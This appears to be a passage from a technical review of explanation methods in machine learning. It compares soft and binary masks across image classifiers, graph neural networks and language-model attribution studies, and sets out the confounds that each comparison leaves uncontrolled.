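Lower is better in both columns, so FIDO did better with either fill. But on the crop metric, the fill mattered more than the search. Switching from a soft mask to FIDO, both with blur, lowered the metric by 0.33. Then switching from blur to the generated fill lowered it by another 0.86, about 70% of the total improvement.

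The soft masks with blur were also a weak baseline. Marking the whole image did slightly better than these masks on both measures, with an error of 59.7% and a crop metric of 1.029 on the full set of 50,000 images. Fong and Vedaldi reported much lower errors of 43% to 44% with tuned cut-offs.

The area penalty may explain this result. Chang and colleagues observed that the soft method needs an area weight about five times as large as FIDO's to produce visually similar maps, yet they gave both methods the same weight in the test on 1,533 images. If they also used equal weights here, the soft masks probably contained stray patches that enlarged the box.

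The methods also differ in other ways. FIDO averages each step over a batch of random masks and gave unsatisfactory results with batches smaller than four, whereas the soft method improves one mask at a time. FIDO used the preservation objective, while Chang and colleagues describe the soft method as using deletion. FIDO also returns a map of probabilities, so its advantage supports searching with binary masks but not showing people a binary result.

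Chang and colleagues also tried combining a soft mask with the generated fill. The generator needs a binary mask, so they applied a cut-off to the soft mask before each fill. The results were very sensitive to the cut-off: raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the crop metric, where lower is better, from 0.595 to 1.103. The best of eight cut-offs scored 0.535, much worse than FIDO's −0.092.

The two experiments give conflicting results on which kind of training locates objects better. This may be partly because one trained a masker on many images and the other optimised a mask for each image. In each experiment, the masks that did worse probably also had penalty weights better suited to the other kind.

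### Two nearly binary methods with very different scores

Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with nine other methods on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The table below includes five of them. Extremal Perturbations, Fong and colleagues' method with sorted mask values, is designed to produce nearly binary masks, as SEAMS is. iGOS++ also optimises masks, and the other three methods produce graded maps from gradients.

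| Method | Deletion, least important first | ROAD, top 10% kept | ROAD, least important removed first | ROAD, most important removed first (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7 | 70.4 | 44.4 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 | 76.2 | 27.4 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 56.4 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 | 83.1 | 51.2 |
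| LeGrad | 56.4 | 26.0 | 71.3 | 23.2 |

With only the top 10% of pixels kept, SEAMS preserved an average class probability of 74.2%, the highest of the ten methods, and Extremal Perturbations preserved 23.7%, the second lowest. On a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16, the figures were 76.3% and 26.2%. Both methods produce nearly binary masks, so that property alone cannot explain SEAMS's high score.

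The gap has several other possible causes. SEAMS optimises a full-size mask and can keep fine detail, while Extremal Perturbations smooths a coarse mask into solid regions. ROAD's fill works better with scattered pixels, which favours SEAMS. Extremal Perturbations may also have fixed its mask at an area other than the 10% used in the test, in which case the tested pixels can include some that the method barely ranked. SEAMS also takes the median of three separately optimised masks, and it randomly crops, rotates and recolours the image during the search. Both methods used 6,000 passes through the classifier, so the amount of computation does not explain the gap.

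The ranking of methods also depends on the claim being tested. LeGrad and iGOS++ do better than SEAMS when ROAD removes the most important pixels first, which is closer to a test of necessity. LeGrad has the best score in the table on that test, but nearly the worst when only 10% of the pixels remain.

Since all four tests use only the order of the pixels, they cannot show whether a map's grey values carry useful information.

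A further experiment casts doubt on whether a high sufficiency score shows that a mask is faithful to one particular network. Trędowicz and colleagues optimised masks for a small transformer (ViT-S/16) and for a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-Tiny), then tested each mask on both networks with 10% of the pixels kept.

| Source of the 10% | Class probability on ViT-S/16 | Class probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
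| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask for ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Mask for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Random pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |

On ViT-S/16, the mask made for the other network did at least as well as ViT-S/16's own mask, though the difference of 1.5 points is small for 100 images. Yet the two networks' masks differ, and in a separate test their regions above 0.5 had an overlap of only 0.13. We cannot tell from the score which of several sufficient regions a given network relies on.

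*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) also tested learned masks, using 500 ImageNet images. Its masks did better on both insertion and deletion than occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output. The insertion curve levelled off once about half of the pixels had been inserted, and the average mask value was also about 0.5. That would fit a mask that keeps half of the image and removes the rest, but a mask full of middle values can have the same average. The two methods are quite different, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of soft values.

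### Soft masks and their thresholded versions on graphs

Some studies of graph networks make a more direct comparison. They score a soft mask, then threshold the same mask and score it again, so the search is the same and only the thresholding differs.

Funke and colleagues did this for GNNExplainer on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, three collections of documents linked by citations. Four graph networks classified each document by topic, and the masks covered both the documents and the words in them. One test replaced masked values with random values from the dataset, and the other set them to zero. The score is the share of cases in which the predicted class stayed the same. Averaged over the twelve combinations of dataset and network, the results were:

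| Replacement | Soft mask | Top 50% kept | Top 30% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random values | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Zero | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Thresholding helped, made little difference or did harm, depending on how much of the input was kept and what replaced the rest. For the standard network on Cora, with random values as the replacement, the soft mask scored 0.71, compared with 0.86 when the top half was kept and 0.72 when the top 30% was kept. The larger selection is expected to score higher because it leaves more of the input intact. A fair comparison would match the amount of input that the soft and binary masks let through.

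On Cora, a gradient map scored 0.15 when used directly as a soft mask, the same as an empty explanation, and 0.89 when the top half of its values were kept. The raw gradients are probably so small that using them as a mask erases nearly all of the input, while thresholding restores half of it. If so, the improvement comes mostly from a change of scale and is little evidence of whether binary masks are more faithful.

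It is also unclear how much the ranking contributed to GNNExplainer's scores. Funke and colleagues measured how evenly each mask spreads its weight over the 1,433 words in Cora. GNNExplainer's masks scored the maximum for evenness, to two decimal places, so their values typically varied by no more than about 7% around the average. Keeping the "top half" of such a mask may be close to keeping a random half. The comparison does not include a score for randomly chosen halves, which would show whether the ranking made a difference.

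ZORRO's binary masks scored higher still with random replacements, but ZORRO, unlike GNNExplainer, searches directly for a high value of this score.

Thresholding a mask can also change the prediction it was meant to explain. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, built an artificial graph by attaching 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes to a larger base. A graph network classified each node by its position in a house, or as outside any house. When they reduced each explanation to its most important links, the predicted class changed in 19% of cases for GNNExplainer, 39% for CF-GNNExplainer and 18% for PGExplainer. When they kept six links from GNNExplainer's explanations, the class changed for 66% of the nodes at the top of a house.

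These figures compare the reduced graph with the original graph, not with the soft mask, so the soft mask may already have changed some predictions before thresholding. The figure for CF-GNNExplainer may also be high because that method looks for the fewest links whose removal changes the prediction, and those links may not be enough to support the prediction by themselves.

The number of links kept also affects agreement with the known answer. For top nodes, GNNExplainer recovered 0.65 of the house when six links were kept and 0.98 when 20 were kept. Himmelhuber and colleagues warn that researchers often choose this number using the known size of the house, information they would not have for real data. They recommend checking whether each thresholded explanation preserves the prediction and, if it doesn't, moving on to the next best one.

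Binary masking can split a graph into disconnected pieces, a problem that does not arise with images. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark based on power grids, notes this problem and reports that soft masking avoids it. A weak link still lets some information pass between two parts of a graph. Removing it can cut them off from each other, so the loss may be much larger than the link's mask value suggests.

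In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), the method with binary masks, GraphMask, scored lower than both GNNExplainer and a method based on the network's own attention weights. The study used these methods to explain networks that coordinate teams of agents in three tasks, including navigation. The paper attributes GraphMask's lack of improvement during training partly to its binary masks, but the three methods also find their masks in different ways, and the study didn't test a soft version of GraphMask.

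Even a shared benchmark may score the two kinds of mask differently. In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) call for a common protocol for soft and binary masks. For some tests, they keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of a soft mask and average the five results, which avoids relying on one cut-off. But they measure agreement with human explanations using an F1 score for binary masks and the area under the precision-recall curve for soft ones, so comparing the two scores doesn't show which kind of mask agrees better.

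### A recent ablation on language models

The most controlled comparison comes from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which ranks the internal components of language models by how much they matter to an output. Its usual version uses a soft top-k mask, which replaces the sharp cut-off with a sigmoid. One variant applies a hard top-k mask to the model but still computes gradients through the sigmoid, as in the straight-through method.

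The soft mask did best across the benchmark's tasks. On one task with the Qwen model, the hard mask and another straight-through variant produced orderings that the paper calls pathological. The method, model and tasks stayed the same, so the result is fairly good evidence that soft masks can make the search easier.

This result is weaker evidence about the final explanation. With the hard mask, the gradients no longer match what the model received, so the variant tests binary masks and biased gradients together. The result also concerns the components of a language model, and partially masking these may have quite different effects from partially masking the pixels of an image.

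An earlier study, *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), handles the mismatch between search and test differently. It trains with relaxed masks, then sets each value to 1 if its expected value is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. A constraint during training concentrates the values at 0 and 1, so thresholding changes them less. Without such a constraint, a thresholded mask may score poorly because of the sudden change at the end rather than a general weakness of binary masks.

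### What differed besides the mask values

| Comparison | Better result | Other differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft and binary maskers (Phang and colleagues) | soft | mask size, suitability of the penalty weights, gradient noise |
| FIDO and soft masks with the same fill (Chang and colleagues) | FIDO | suitability of the area weight, averaging over batches, possibly the objective |
| SEAMS and Extremal Perturbations (Trędowicz and colleagues) | SEAMS, though both are nearly binary | resolution, smoothing, area, fill, median of three masks |
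| GNNExplainer before and after thresholding (Funke and colleagues) | depends on the share kept | amount of input left visible |
| GraphMask and two other methods (*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*) | the other two | the whole method |
| Soft and hard top-k (*Matryoshka attribution*) | soft | match between gradients and masks |

Most of these comparisons vary either the masks used during the search or the form of the final mask, and the two can have opposite effects. A soft search might find a better region, for instance, while making the final mask binary gives a clearer explanation. None of the image comparisons above uses the design needed to separate these effects. Researchers would need to search once with soft masks and once with binary masks, tuning the penalty weights separately for each, and test both results in soft and thresholded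 form. All four cases would need the same classifier, fill and total mask area.
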